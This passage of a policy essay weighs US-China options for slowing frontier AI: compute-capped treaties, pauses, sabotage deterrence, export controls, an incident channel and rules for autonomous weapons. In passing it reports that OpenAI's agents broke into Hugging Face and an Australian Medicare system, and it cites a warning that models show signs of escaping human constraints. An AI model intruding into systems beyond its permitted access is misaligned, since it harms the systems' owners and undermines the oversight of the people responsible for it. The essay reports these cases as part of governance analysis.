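| **Lifland** | An American pause, then a negotiated slowdown | Depends on the deal, which could be the treaty above | America resumes as slowly as it can without losing to China, and tries to slow China down |
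| **Hendrycks and colleagues** | No treaty, but each state knows that a bid for dominance invites sabotage | Spying and other national intelligence | Cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres if necessary |
| **Amodei** | Democracies govern the pace, with chip export controls on China | Embedded evaluators in companies at home | Governments can block models at home, and export controls limit China |

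The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone from keeping the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to perform 10²⁴. But the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. After two more years of this, the same chips could train an equally capable model in less than seven months. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Inspectors would have to monitor the researchers, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

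The authors acknowledge serious drawbacks. The world would go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse the power to monitor computing and researchers. They consider a halt less dangerous than a race that could leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence. However, if making AI safe turns out to be easier than they think, a halt lasting decades would mean many deaths that better medicine could have prevented.

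Timing is an even harder problem for the plan. The plan is to stop before AI can automate much of AI research, because after that the treaty would also have to control how people use existing models, which requires much more intrusive inspections. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests there may be little time left.

Lifland's plan risks giving China an advantage for nothing in return, because if America pauses before negotiating, China can prolong the talks while its companies catch up. He thinks a pause would show China that America is serious, and his plan allows America to resume if the Chinese government is determined to race. The pause would have to be short unless China responded, so a clear deadline would help, though China might also learn from it how long to stall.

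The threat of sabotage has the great advantage of needing neither trust nor a treaty. But each state must judge from incomplete intelligence whether a rival is close to dominance. A mistaken attack on a data centre could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent, and a state that expects an attack has reason to hide its work. The threat also makes treaties harder to reach. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, states will be reluctant to show inspectors their data centres if the visits help a rival plan to disable them.

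### How much time the American lead provides

Amodei's plan depends on how far ahead America is. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023. The gap in chips seems larger than the gap in models. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, says Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", though he was defending his government's export controls at the time.

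Suppose American developers are seven months ahead of Chinese developers and could build a particular dangerous system in 12 months at full speed. Chinese developers would then need 19 months. The United States could delay by at most seven months before falling behind, whether it stopped or slowed down. If export controls cut the speed of Chinese progress by a third, China would need 28.5 months, and the United States could delay by up to 16.5 months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of safety work, so his plan would work only if the controls were about that effective or China also agreed to slow down.

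Lifland objects that a year or two would not be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is too short to allow this. He was responding to an essay in which Amodei rejected a pause, arguing that AI can be built safely, that its benefits are great, and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first. The two disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is, so estimating the American lead cannot resolve their disagreement.

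Export controls may also become less effective. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more restrictions will only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. Bessent reported that China had ordered few of the second-tier Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy, because it is trying to develop its own. In mid-November the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Each new restriction may slow China for a few years but make it less dependent on American chips later. It also gives the Chinese government a reason to doubt that America wants a slowdown for the sake of safety.

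### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. They held no more official talks for over two years, which Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing called remarkable given the pace of AI development. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao argues that the two countries can cooperate on practical matters while they compete.

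In May 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart the talks. At their September summit in Washington they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

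The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the American government. A quick warning could correct that. But Washington can warn Beijing only about incidents it knows of, and OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion. Requiring developers to report such incidents to their own governments would therefore make the channel more useful.

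EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the governments also have not said who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies that can evaluate models and act on the results.

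Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but he also described the rule as covering only "major" military actions. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the rule will work. The difference in wording matters because people ordered the war on Iran, so the narrower rule would have allowed every strike in it, including the one on the school. A rule about each decision would at least raise the question of how long a person must spend on a target.

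Some Chinese officials may also fear losing control of AI. In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

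The essay is some evidence that the two governments are in an assurance game, but it is not conclusive, because a country that is behind benefits when the leader slows down, whether or not it believes AI is dangerous. An offer from China or the United States to let inspectors into its data centres would be much stronger evidence.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Other countries have their own talks. In July the UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a separate UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft the text. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without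 committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

Such rules will be hard to verify. A drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that does not, and an army could switch between them with a software update. To check, an inspector would have to read the software, which might also reveal how to jam or deceive the drone. Coe and Vaynman's theory therefore suggests that any agreement will probably resemble the Biological Weapons Convention, with a clear rule and little inspection. Such an agreement could still influence armies that want to obey the law, and give soldiers a rule to cite when they report violations.

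### Countries and models outside an agreement

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier developers, but other countries could continue development. Scher and colleagues expect that without worldwide enforcement, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their treaty would offer other countries security and access to computing for permitted uses, and would use export controls and sanctions to put pressure on those that refused to join. Few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so the two countries could probably stop most others from building large data centres for some time.

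The record on limiting the spread of nuclear weapons is somewhat encouraging. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and only nine countries have them today, although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. An agreement can therefore slow the spread of a technology even when some countries stay outside it. But each new nuclear state has to produce or obtain its own uranium or plutonium, whereas anyone can copy a published AI model at almost no cost.

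Openly released models would be a problem even if every government signed. A treaty can forbid new releases, but people could still adapt the copies they already have, which takes far less computing than the original training. For example, further training of a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, which sixteen chips could do in less than a day. If inspectors counted only the new training, it would be about a twenty-fifth of the proposed treaty's threshold for requiring approval.

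Brookings lists how to handle open models among the issues American and Chinese negotiators still have to address. Developers in both countries publish these models, and many companies and researchers depend on them. The two governments could continue to allow most releases, but before a developer in either country publishes a model with dangerous abilities, they would have to agree on which abilities are too dangerous to release.
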